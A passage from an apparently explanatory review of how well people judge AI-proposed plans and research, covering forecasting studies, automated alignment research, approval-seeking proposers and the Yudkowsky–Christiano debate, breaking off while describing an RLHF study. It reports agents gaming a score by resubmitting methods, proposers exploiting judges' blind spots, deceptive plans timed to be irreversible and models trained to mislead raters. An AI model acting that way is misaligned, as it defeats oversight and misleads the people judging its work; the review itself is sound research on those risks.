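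Forecasters did better in schools, where an experienced person might know the situation well. Štefánik, Nehyba and colleagues (2026), in *Edustories*, collected 1,492 accounts in which Czech trainee teachers described a difficult situation in class, how they responded and how it turned out. Five education experts read 310 of these accounts without the outcomes. Each expert rated how appropriate the trainee's response was, from −2 to +2, and the researchers converted the ratings into predictions of failure, short-term success or lasting success. The experts' individual accuracy ranged from 57% to 64%.

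Lasting success was the most common outcome in the full collection, at about 45%. If the 310 cases had the same mix, someone who always predicted lasting success would have been right about that often, and the experts closed 23–35% of the gap between that and perfect prediction. They agreed with one another in 83% of cases, far more often than they were right. Like the NeurIPS committees, they could share a view of what good work looks like and still be wrong.

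The experts identified 72% of the lasting successes, and their errors were mostly failures that they rated as short-term successes. This weakness would be dangerous in someone who has to reject disastrous plans, but the scoring may have exaggerated it. Only a rating of −2 counted as a prediction of failure, so an expert who gave a −1 because she expected the response to fail was marked wrong. The trainees also reported the outcomes themselves, and some may have misjudged how well they did.

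These studies show that people's forecasts are often poor, but they don't show that judging a plan is as hard as making one. To show that, researchers would have to measure how good a plan the same judges could make. Someone who can't tell which of 54 exercise programmes will work best may be no better at designing one.

### Do people who make plans judge them better?

In *Balancing on the Creative Highwire*, Berg (2016) asked 339 circus professionals to forecast how well audiences would like new acts, then measured the acts' success with 13,248 audience members. Some of the professionals were creators, who devise acts, and others were managers, who only decide which acts to put on. Creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they had no such advantage with their own acts. Their advantage was also weaker if they had previously had success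 with poor ideas.

The field study can't show that creating acts made anyone a better judge, since people with a good sense of what audiences like may be more likely to become creators. Berg also ran a laboratory experiment, which suggested that the difference may come from the role itself, because creators generate and evaluate ideas while managers only evaluate them.

If Berg is right, making and judging are partly linked skills, and a person who only judges misses practice that would improve her judgment. But creators judged their own acts poorly, which is a reason to have makers judge one another's work instead of their own. A flood engineer might choose better among the river city's five plans than an administrator who has never designed one, provided that none of the plans is the engineer's own.

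### Alignment research contains both kinds of task

Leike hoped that AI systems could take over alignment research because people would find the results easier to judge than to produce. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this is much truer of some parts of the field than others. Work is easiest to evaluate when a score measures its success. Ordinary experimental science is harder, since people must judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it implies, but new experiments can correct mistakes. What Carlsmith calls conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because it yields neither predictions to test nor proofs to check. It includes arguments about dangers that nobody can yet observe and the overall case that a new system is safe.

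People have to judge conceptual research by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith says in a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* that human evaluation has a better track record in sciences such as biology and physics than in philosophy or in predicting the future. He is most optimistic about automating experimental work, and he hopes that doing a lot of it would help people automate conceptual work safely.

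A study from August 2026 shows how far AI systems can get with a score to aim at. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery of the user. For each kind, five agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five standard tests. On each test, the method's score was

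(trained model − untrained model) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model).

The overall score was the geometric mean of these, so a poor result on one test lowered it more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 33%, compared with an ordinary average of 43%. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero.

The best methods improved behaviour in all ten cases, including on a further test the agents never saw. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while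 the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best attempt biases the agents' figure upwards, as the optimizer's curse predicts, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Half an hour of training showed whether each of these methods worked, so nobody had to forecast it. People had already done the difficult judging when they chose the tests. Their choice mattered because agents that worked towards a single test found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance.

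Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. If nobody has noticed a kind of bad behaviour, there is no test for it, so the agents have nothing to improve. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than half an hour.

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the parts of alignment research that have no such score. They call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is judging how well an honesty test predicts what a far more capable system would do once people relied on it. Researchers can't safely check by releasing the system and watching, because a wrong answer could be catastrophic before anyone corrected it.

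Another such task is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some evidence that a new AI system is not scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose a judge starts with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the chance to about 0.02%. But suppose they all rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and after reading them she should still give that theory a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the chance is still 20%. The overall chance of scheming is then about 2%, more than 80 times the estimate that assumed independence, even though no single paper contains a mistake she could have caught.

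## How well do people judge plans that AI systems propose?

The studies of exercise programmes, software changes and business plans tested how well people forecast the results of other people's plans. Researchers have also begun to test people on plans from AI systems. The studies of research ideas come closest to the river manager's position, because a research idea is a plan for a project, and someone has to decide whether to pursue it before anyone has run the experiments.

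### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Hashimoto and Yang first collected ideas for new prompting techniques, which are ways of wording instructions so that a language model answers better. The ideas came from human experts and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert reviewers scored them without knowing which came from the AI. They then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from that study, as reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025).

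For the new study, each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Nineteen received an idea from a human and 24 received one from an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the test data, but not the method itself. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

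| Average score | AI ideas, before testing | AI ideas, after testing | Human ideas, before testing | Human ideas, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before testing, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, and each lead was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. After testing, the human ideas scored higher on all four, but not significantly, so the study doesn't show that they were better. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure, which shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones.

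In a second comparison, Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, and the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. But each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general, so this analysis overstates the strength of the evidence.

The random assignment is valuable because it shows what happened to ideas that a judge would have turned down. *rTaste* (2026), which tests the research judgment of AI agents, describes work in which researchers record their expectations but fully test only the best-supported hypotheses, so nobody learns whether they were right about the others. A city that builds one set of flood defences likewise never sees how the other four would have done.

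Reviewers in the study scored the same ideas before and after testing, so the correlation between the two scores is a rough measure of judging accuracy. For AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.02 for novelty, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. For human ideas, the correlations were 0.02, −0.08, 0.16 and 0.21, in the same order. These figures are very uncertain. With only 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and even the −0.32 for excitement could be due to chance. The later scores are also opinions, though reviewers had seen the test results when they gave them.

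The reviewers couldn't reliably tell which AI ideas would do well, and they overrated the AI ideas as a group. Someone who used their scores to choose from a mix of AI and human ideas would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out to be no better than the human ones and possibly worse.

### Why did the AI ideas' scores fall?

Part of the fall may come from how the AI ideas were selected for the study. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the AI system sampled many ideas, while each human expert contributed one. Either an automatic ranker or a person then chose which AI ideas to include. If the selection favored the same superficial features as the reviewers did, the optimizer's curse would have inflated the AI ideas' scores before testing.

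Reviewers also had little evidence to judge by before the ideas were tested. One called an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and would judge it favourably only if the experiments worked. Once they had results, reviewers noticed weaknesses they had rarely mentioned before, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and unsuitable measures of success. Most of these were flaws in the plan, and a careful reader could in principle have found some of them without running the experiments.

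In six cases, the researcher didn't carry out part of the AI idea as written. One idea was to have native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher used a language model instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six cases, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores, so these substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

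The result of testing an idea depends partly on who carries it out. *IdeaScientist* (2026) objects to such experiments for this reason and because of their cost. To check for this problem, Si and colleagues had reviewers rate how faithfully each project followed its idea, and the averages were nearly identical, at 6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones. Code quality was the same. However, researchers spent an average of 94 hours on AI ideas and 113 on human ones, which might account for some of the difference. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all of them for personal reasons.

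A broader limit is that all the ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned prompting, which is quick and cheap to test. A newer system may propose ideas that hold up better when tested, but that wouldn't by itself make people more accurate at choosing among them.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Scoring an idea on a scale may be harder than comparing it with another idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave experts pairs of methods and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. Both methods in a pair came from the same published paper, so the researchers knew which had done better, and they removed the results from the descriptions. The 25 experts, five for each of five topics, judged 45 pairs in total and spent about nine minutes on each.

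| Judge | Share of the 45 pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, identified afterwards | 60.0% |
| AI system trained on earlier results | 64.4% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% on average |

The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, about what chance would give. The figure for the best experts isn't evidence of skill either, because Wen and colleagues identified them using the same 45 pairs. Each topic had nine pairs on average, and if five people tossed a coin for each of nine pairs, the luckiest would typically be right about 69% of the time.

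The experts agreed with one another only a little more than they would have by chance. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also found that experts often chose the more mathematically complex idea in a pair even when it was the worse one.

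With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The AI system got seven more pairs right, but that difference could also be due to chance. The pairs were probably harder than usual, since the same system reached 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, and experts might also have done better on that test. The ideas came from human researchers, so the experiment measures how well people compare untested ideas, not how they respond to AI proposals. The result is still a reason for caution about having people choose from menus of plans, because these experts were choosing between only two options in their own field.

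### Everyday plans that looked fine

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested 248 people recruited online on everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. An AI agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's, wrote a plan for each of six tasks and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the plans were good and three were flawed.

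The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Two groups received the plans as the agent had written them, and the other two could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. In one group of each pair, the agent then carried out the plan alone. In the other, participants could approve or correct each action. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The table shows the answers of the 63 participants who couldn't change anything, along with how often the agent succeeded for them.

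| Job | Plan | Participants who trusted it | Agent succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm changes | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Week in Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Across the two groups that received unedited plans, people trusted 87% of the good plans and 87% of the flawed ones. He et al. report that trust matched the quality of the plan about half the time, which is what someone would score by trusting all six plans. One participant said they left most plans unchanged because "they looked fine", and others praised how clear and organised the plans were.

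The currency plan read well but failed because of a small flaw. The agent could perform only one action for each main step, and the plan put both exchanges into a single step, so the agent always missed one of them. The tutorial had explained this limit, but 89% of these participants still trusted the plan. Watching the agent carry it out helped many of them see the problem, but 52% still trusted the outcome even though an exchange was missing.

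Some of the misplaced trust was more reasonable than the grading suggests. He and colleagues counted trust in the credit card plan as a mistake because the plan had a flaw, yet the plan worked 78% of the time. The plan for Japan was good, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. To predict what would happen, people had to judge the agent as well as the plan, just as the river manager has to consider who will operate the reservoir gates.

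Letting people edit the plans did not improve them overall. Editing raised the average quality of the currency plan, and the agent then succeeded in 10–13% of cases instead of never. But it lowered the quality of all three good plans, and the alarm job's success rate fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Averaged over all six jobs, the four groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly. People who could correct the agent's actions did better on the trip to Japan, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. They could see at that point that the itinerary was wrong, which they could not have seen from the plan.

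The participants were not flood engineers, and they had little reason to be careful. No real money was at risk, and He and colleagues paid a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. A bank customer with her own savings at stake would probably check more carefully. The rule that made the currency plan fail was also a quirk of the software. Even so, participants knew what each job required and could have checked the plan against the request line by line.

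### A puzzle with exact rules

People judge plans better when they can check every step against fixed rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Nothing in this puzzle happens by chance, so anyone can check a plan by following the robot step by step.

Participants decided whether to accept or reject two plans from each of four planners. One planner was a conventional search program whose plans were always right. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong. One of these gave only a plan, another added an explanation, and the third let people choose a step from which the model would rewrite the plan.

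| Planner | Correct decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Search program, always right | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o, plan only | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with rewriting | 1.38 |

With the plain GPT-4o planner, people made the right decision 76% of the time, clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They still got about a quarter wrong, although they had the complete rules and a plan short enough to follow by hand. The search program's plans were all right, but people rejected about one in eight of them.

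Participants did significantly better with explanations, but in that condition they were told, before deciding, whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. With the plain planner, they decided before learning the answer. The comparison mostly shows that people usually believe a correct verdict, and it isn't evidence that explanations help them find mistakes. Even when given the verdict, participants made the wrong decision about 12% of the time.

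Rewriting tended to raise people's trust in the planner without improving their judgment of its plans. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the planner that rewrote its plans rose from 4.12 to 4.45 after people used it, while trust in the plain planner fell from 3.97 to 3.85. People judged the rewritten plans slightly less accurately than the plain ones. Neither difference between the two planners was significant, so chance could explain both. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a planner will correct itself when asked to revise, and then check the new plan less carefully. If they are right, a manager who sends the tunnel plan back for changes may become more confident in it even if the pumps still depend on the same substation.

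With two plans per planner, each average is based on only about 60 decisions. Chen and colleagues describe the study as preliminary, and testing their suggestion about revision would require a larger one.

### Checking work that an agent has finished

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in an agent's record of its work. The agent operated a web browser and ran code, and the record listed its actions alongside screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They judged finished work, not plans, so the studies are only indirect evidence about choosing plans.

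In the first study, people gave the agent three jobs at once and could intervene whenever they wanted. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium ticket calculations. In six of the ticket calculations, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

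The second study compared three summaries of the record. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a written summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who approved wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A list of steps can look sensible even when the agent makes a mistake within one of them, and a plan is mostly a list of steps.

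In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with a new one they built, which linked the checklist to the full record. This time the agent used GPT-5. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
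| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when approving a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display didn't help people catch more errors. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting two fewer right answers, based on the counts in the table, which are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. They also became more confident in the wrong answers they approved. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed, because the checklist showed a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met.

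Participants in this study could use the browser, and many did the task themselves. Someone judging flood plans can't do that, because it would mean building the defences. However, participants had only about five minutes per answer, and a city would give its manager far longer.

### What newer studies have tested

Several studies from 2026 use much stronger models than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, but they answer different questions. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists rated AI-generated hypotheses based on the puzzles in their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers then measured how closely AI judges matched the scientists' ratings, but this comparison can't show whether those ratings were correct.

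Chen and colleagues compared AI agents with safety researchers and measured how well each idea worked. They judged the ideas by a test score, so the study doesn't show how well a person would have chosen among them.

Another study concerns the options that people are given to judge. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine language models the earlier work that each of 11,683 published papers built on, so that the models proposed ideas from the same starting point as the human researchers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas aimed to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main approach in 23–39% of the models' ideas and 5% of the human ones.

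If one model writes all the plans, they may therefore resemble one another more than plans from several people would, and a judge gains less by choosing among similar plans. Asking several models might not help much, because all nine in the study leaned the same way. The study has limits. An AI model assigned the categories, though its labels agreed well with two researchers' judgments on a sample of 150 papers. The human ideas had all passed peer review, while the models' ideas had not been screened. Chen and colleagues also compared ideas across thousands of different starting points, so they didn't measure how similar ten plans for the same problem would be.

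None of these studies measures how well people choose among several AI plans that are better than any they could have made themselves. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random, Wen and colleagues used human ideas, and the other experiments mostly asked people to approve or reject one plan or answer at a time. To measure this, researchers would have to ask people to write their own plans, let them choose among several AI plans, and then carry out every plan, including the rejected ones. That would take a lot of work, since Si and colleagues needed about 100 hours to test each idea.

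### Which standards of success do people meet?

The lowest standard is that a judge choose a better plan than her own. The selection formula gives a rough idea of whether the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study could have done that. The AI ideas averaged 4.13 for effectiveness after testing, and the reviewers' accuracy was 0.17. Individual reviews of those ideas had a standard deviation of 1.94, which is a generous figure for how much the ideas themselves differed. The expected score of the best-looking of ten AI ideas is then at most

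4.13 + 0.17 × 1.94 × 1.54 = 4.64.

That is slightly below the 4.78 that the human ideas averaged, so an average expert would have done about as well with her own idea. With a hundred ideas to choose from, the figure rises to 4.96, slightly better than her own idea. If the reviewers' true accuracy was 0.54, at the top of the plausible range, ten ideas would be enough for an expected score of 5.74. If it was below zero, choosing would have lowered the expected score. The study is too small to determine which is true.

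If a newer system's ideas averaged more than 4.78 after testing, an average expert would probably do better picking one at random than using her own idea. As AI planners improve, people may therefore meet the lowest standard more often without getting better at judging plans.

The safety standard requires a judge to reject every disastrous plan, and people fell well short of it. Nine in ten participants trusted a currency plan that never worked, and technology workers approved 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. A judge who rejected 13 of every 24 bad plans, as they did with wrong answers, would reject three independent bad plans in a row only about 16% of the time. These experiments had low stakes, and people would surely take more care over a tunnel that could ruin a city. But the experiments give no reason to think that care alone would prevent nearly all such errors, since people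 also made mistakes on a puzzle whose rules they could follow step by step.

The highest standard for a judge is to recognise the best plan proposed. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study could not reliably pick the better of two ideas, and picking the best of five or ten is harder. Reviewers' scores for AI ideas were also a poor guide to which would work best. People might recognise the best plan when it is far better than the others, as a very capable system's best plan might be, but neither study tested such a case.

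## What changes when plans are made to win approval?

Nobody in those experiments had built a proposer to exploit the judges' mistakes. If people train an AI system on their approval, or have it search for the plan they will rate highest, it succeeds by proposing plans that look good to them. A plan can look good because it is good or because the judge misses its flaws. An honest proposer looks for plans that are good and reports any flaws it has found. An approval-seeking proposer and an honest one may offer the same plans most of the time, which makes them hard to tell apart.

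A proposer can exploit a judge's mistakes without intending to deceive her. Training on approval strengthens whatever habits earned high ratings, including those the judge rated highly by mistake. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to maximise their ratings learns to produce outputs they overrate.

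### A rare plan that looks excellent

Suppose the river manager scores every possible flood plan perfectly except for a rare kind, here called a trap, that looks excellent but fails.

| Kind of plan | Number in every 10,000 | Manager's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 6,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Fair | 3,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Good | 990 | 80 | 80 |
| Trap | 10 | 95 | −100 |

Her judging accuracy across all these plans is 0.95, far higher than any judge's in the experiments. But among the plans she scores at 80 or more, the correlation between score and value is −1, because the traps are the only plans she scores higher than the good ones.

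Now suppose a proposer considers a number of plans drawn at random from this mix and submits the one she would score highest.

| Plans considered | Chance of submitting a trap | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 35 | 35 |
| 10 | 1% | 70 | 68 |
| 30 | 3% | 79 | 73 |
| 100 | 10% | 81 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 89 | −34 |

Considering more plans helps the city until the proposer reaches about 30. Beyond that, the submitted plans get worse on average while their scores keep rising, so the manager cannot detect the decline from the scores. An honest proposer that considered 1,000 plans and submitted the one with the highest true value would almost certainly give her a plan worth 80.

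This differs from the optimizer's curse, in which the judge's errors are random. With random errors, having more plans to choose from makes her pick fall further short of her estimate, but the pick still gets better on average. In this example the manager's pick gets worse, because her errors are concentrated in plans that the search is sure to find eventually. Limiting the search to about 30 plans would solve the problem here, but she could work out that limit only if she knew how common the traps were.

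### Proposers with interests of their own

Economists have studied proposers whose goals differ from the judge's. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) consider an agent who knows which projects are available and brings one of them to a principal. The principal can check what that project is worth to both of them, but she doesn't know what else the agent could have brought. She can't pay the agent to choose differently and can only announce in advance which projects she will approve.

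Suppose a builder can always offer the city a levee, worth 30 to the city and 25 in profit to him. There is a 60% chance that he can also offer a basin, worth 70 to the city but only 10 to him. If the manager approves anything that benefits the city, he always brings the levee and the city gets 30. If she refuses levees, even though she knows they would benefit the city, he brings the basin whenever he can, and the city gets 42 on average (0.6 × 70).

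In Armstrong and Vickers' basic model, the principal should set a higher standard for projects that benefit the agent more, and she has to stick to it. When the builder arrives with a levee and says that no basin is possible, she would gain 30 by accepting the levee, but a builder who expects her to accept it will never bring a basin. If the agent has to work to find projects, though, a strict rule can discourage the search, and the principal may do better to allow some projects that harm her slightly.

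The model assumes that the principal can tell what the proposed project is worth. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), however, only the adviser knows what each project is worth. The adviser and the principal agree about which project is better, but the adviser gives no weight to what the principal could gain by rejecting them all.

For example, suppose a basin is worth 80 or 40 and the gates are worth 70 or 50, with all four combinations equally likely. An engineering firm knows the true values. It cares about the value of whatever the city builds and gets nothing if the city builds neither. The manager could instead spend the money on a regional scheme worth 65.

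If the firm always recommended the better plan, a recommended basin would be worth 80 but recommended gates only 60 on average. The manager would refuse the gates and join the regional scheme. The firm would then have a reason to recommend the basin every time, so its recommendation would no longer help the manager tell which plan was better.

The stable outcome lies in between. When the basin is worth 40 and the gates 50, the firm panders by recommending the basin two times out of three, although both sides would prefer the gates. Pandering makes recommendations of the gates rarer and more credible. When the firm does recommend the gates, they are worth 65 on average, and the manager accepts the recommendation 80% of the time. She ends up with 68.3 on average.

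The manager would get 70 if she could promise to accept whatever the firm recommended, because the firm would then have no reason to pander. But accepting everything isn't usually the best promise, and Che, Dessein and Kartik find that some pandering remains even under the best rule without payments. Another remedy is to change the firm's incentives so that it also gains when it rightly advises the city to build nothing. The firm could then be honest in every case, and the manager would get about 74.

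The second remedy also applies to AI systems. Like the engineering firm, a system rewarded only for plans that people accept has nothing to gain from reporting that none of its plans is worth carrying out. People could reward it for such reports that turn out to be right. But both models assume that the judge knows what the proposer wants and that the proposer gains only from what gets built. The people training an AI system may not know what it has learned to pursue.

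### Can people check a decisive plan?

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky is concerned with what he calls pivotal acts, actions big enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. He concludes that no AI system will produce a plan for one that people can check first and then safely use. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. If people couldn't have made the plan themselves, it relies on facts about the world that they don't know.
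2. People who don't know those facts can't work out everything the plan would do.
3. A proposer with other goals can pick a plan whose harm lies among the effects they can't work out.
4. One such plan is enough for a disaster.

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the conclusion "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

The claim that such plans rely on unknown facts is true of only some plans. The manager may never have thought of emptying the reservoirs, but she knows every fact the idea depends on. Christiano thinks it is very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things that people don't, or much the same things slightly better. He also rejects the idea that safety requires a single decisive act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions to research, which people would have a better chance of understanding one at a time.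 Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest when a very capable system proposes something drastic.

Yudkowsky argues that people can't work out the results of a plan that relies on unknown facts, and gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine uses laws of physics that nobody had yet discovered. But that person could switch it on and feel the cold air. A trial can confirm that a plan does what its proposer promised, even if the judge doesn't know why, but it is much less likely to reveal what else the plan does. People used CFC refrigerants for more than forty years before chemists realised, in 1974, that these chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

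The third step adds a proposer that is trying to fool the judge. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can be sure of seeing through an equally intelligent human with different goals, let alone a smarter system. Wentworth makes a similar point about software, where a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack because an attacker needs only one. Christiano agrees that this asymmetry causes most of the difficulty, since an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw while a defender has to check the whole program. But he expects that people could recognise the flaw once someone showed it to them, and he is also willing to send back unclear plans. Wentworth is less sure that explanations help, and cites jury trials, which he considers wildly unreliable. If jurors often can't tell which lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's case, people judging plans may not be able to either.

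The disagreement depends mostly on whether one bad plan is enough for disaster. Christiano argues that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching each fault. Suppose a proposer slips ten bad plans into its work over a year, and the judge has an independent 30% chance of catching each. She has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of catching at least one. She would then know not to trust the proposer, and people could retrain it or stop using it. But if the first bad plan is irreversible, it has a 70% chance of getting past her, and catching a later one would be too late. A proposer could also behave well until an irreversible plan came up.

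So Christiano's answer works for a long series of modest plans that people can undo, while Yudkowsky's argument applies to a single plan that they can't undo. Flood defences fall somewhere in between, because a city can replace a bad pump but can't undo a flood.

### Counting the plans that look good

Leike proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to take over alignment research from people. In the discussion that followed, a reader gave a counting argument that human approval would be a poor guide to that system's work.

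The reader imagined every possible text of 10,000 bits, roughly a page of writing. There are 2^10,000 of them. Perhaps 2^1,000 are coherent English, 2^200 would look to a human reviewer like promising ideas for aligning AI, and 2^100 of those would actually work. If a system picked at random among the promising-looking texts, its chance of picking one that worked would be

2^100 ÷ 2^200 = 2^−100,

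or less than one in a million trillion trillion. To make a working proposal likely, the system would need another 100 bits of selection towards truth, and selecting still harder for what looks good to the reviewer can't supply them.

More careful review improves the odds that an approved text works. The reader guessed that an expert who spent a day on each text might approve 2^250 of them, and one who spent five years on each might approve 2^150. Even with five years of review, only about one approved text in a quadrillion would work.

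These figures are guesses. A more basic objection is that the argument applies equally to proposals written by people, since far more bad proposals than good ones would persuade a reviewer no matter who wrote them. Yet people who try to write good proposals don't produce only persuasive nonsense. The conclusion also hardly depends on how skilled the reviewer is, unless she is nearly perfect. One participant took this as a sign that counting proposals leaves out what matters most.

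The counting argument leaves out how the proposer chooses. People who write proposals reason from evidence and try to get things right, so they don't pick at random from all the proposals that would persuade a reviewer. A defender of the argument replied that people can examine their own reasoning and trust the process that led to a proposal. An AI system's reasoning may be so unlike theirs that it could more easily invent a convincing line of reasoning than follow one. The counting argument therefore shows that a reviewer's approval is weak evidence unless there is a separate reason to think the proposer was aiming at the truth. It doesn't show that most AI proposals will be bad.

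This also weakens one of Leike's arguments, that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Another participant pointed out that human researchers make honest mistakes but seldom choose unsafe proposals because they look safe. Readers of a human proposal rely partly on its author's good faith, which they can't assume in an AI system trained to win approval.

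Leike distinguished the claim that people can evaluate such proposals more easily than they can produce them from the much stronger claim that they would never accept a bad one. He thought the stronger claim was unlikely, but that if it were true, training on human approval should be enough for the first useful systems. He also noted that accepting a bad proposal does more damage than rejecting a good one, because an AI system can always produce more proposals. A very strict judge would therefore still get good proposals eventually, provided that her strictness removed the deceptive ones. In the trap example, however, a manager who accepted only plans that scored above 90 would accept only traps.

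Formal standards are harder to exploit. Wentworth has argued that people can easily judge work in mathematics and physics because those fields have exact definitions that hold up under pressure, which alignment research still lacks. Christiano replied that recognising good work can be far from trivial and still be much easier than producing it. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle.

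### Training on approval makes wrong answers convincing

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

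Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one that learned from judgments on this task and one that learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. They rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because people checking programs had tended to rely on a few such tests. 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

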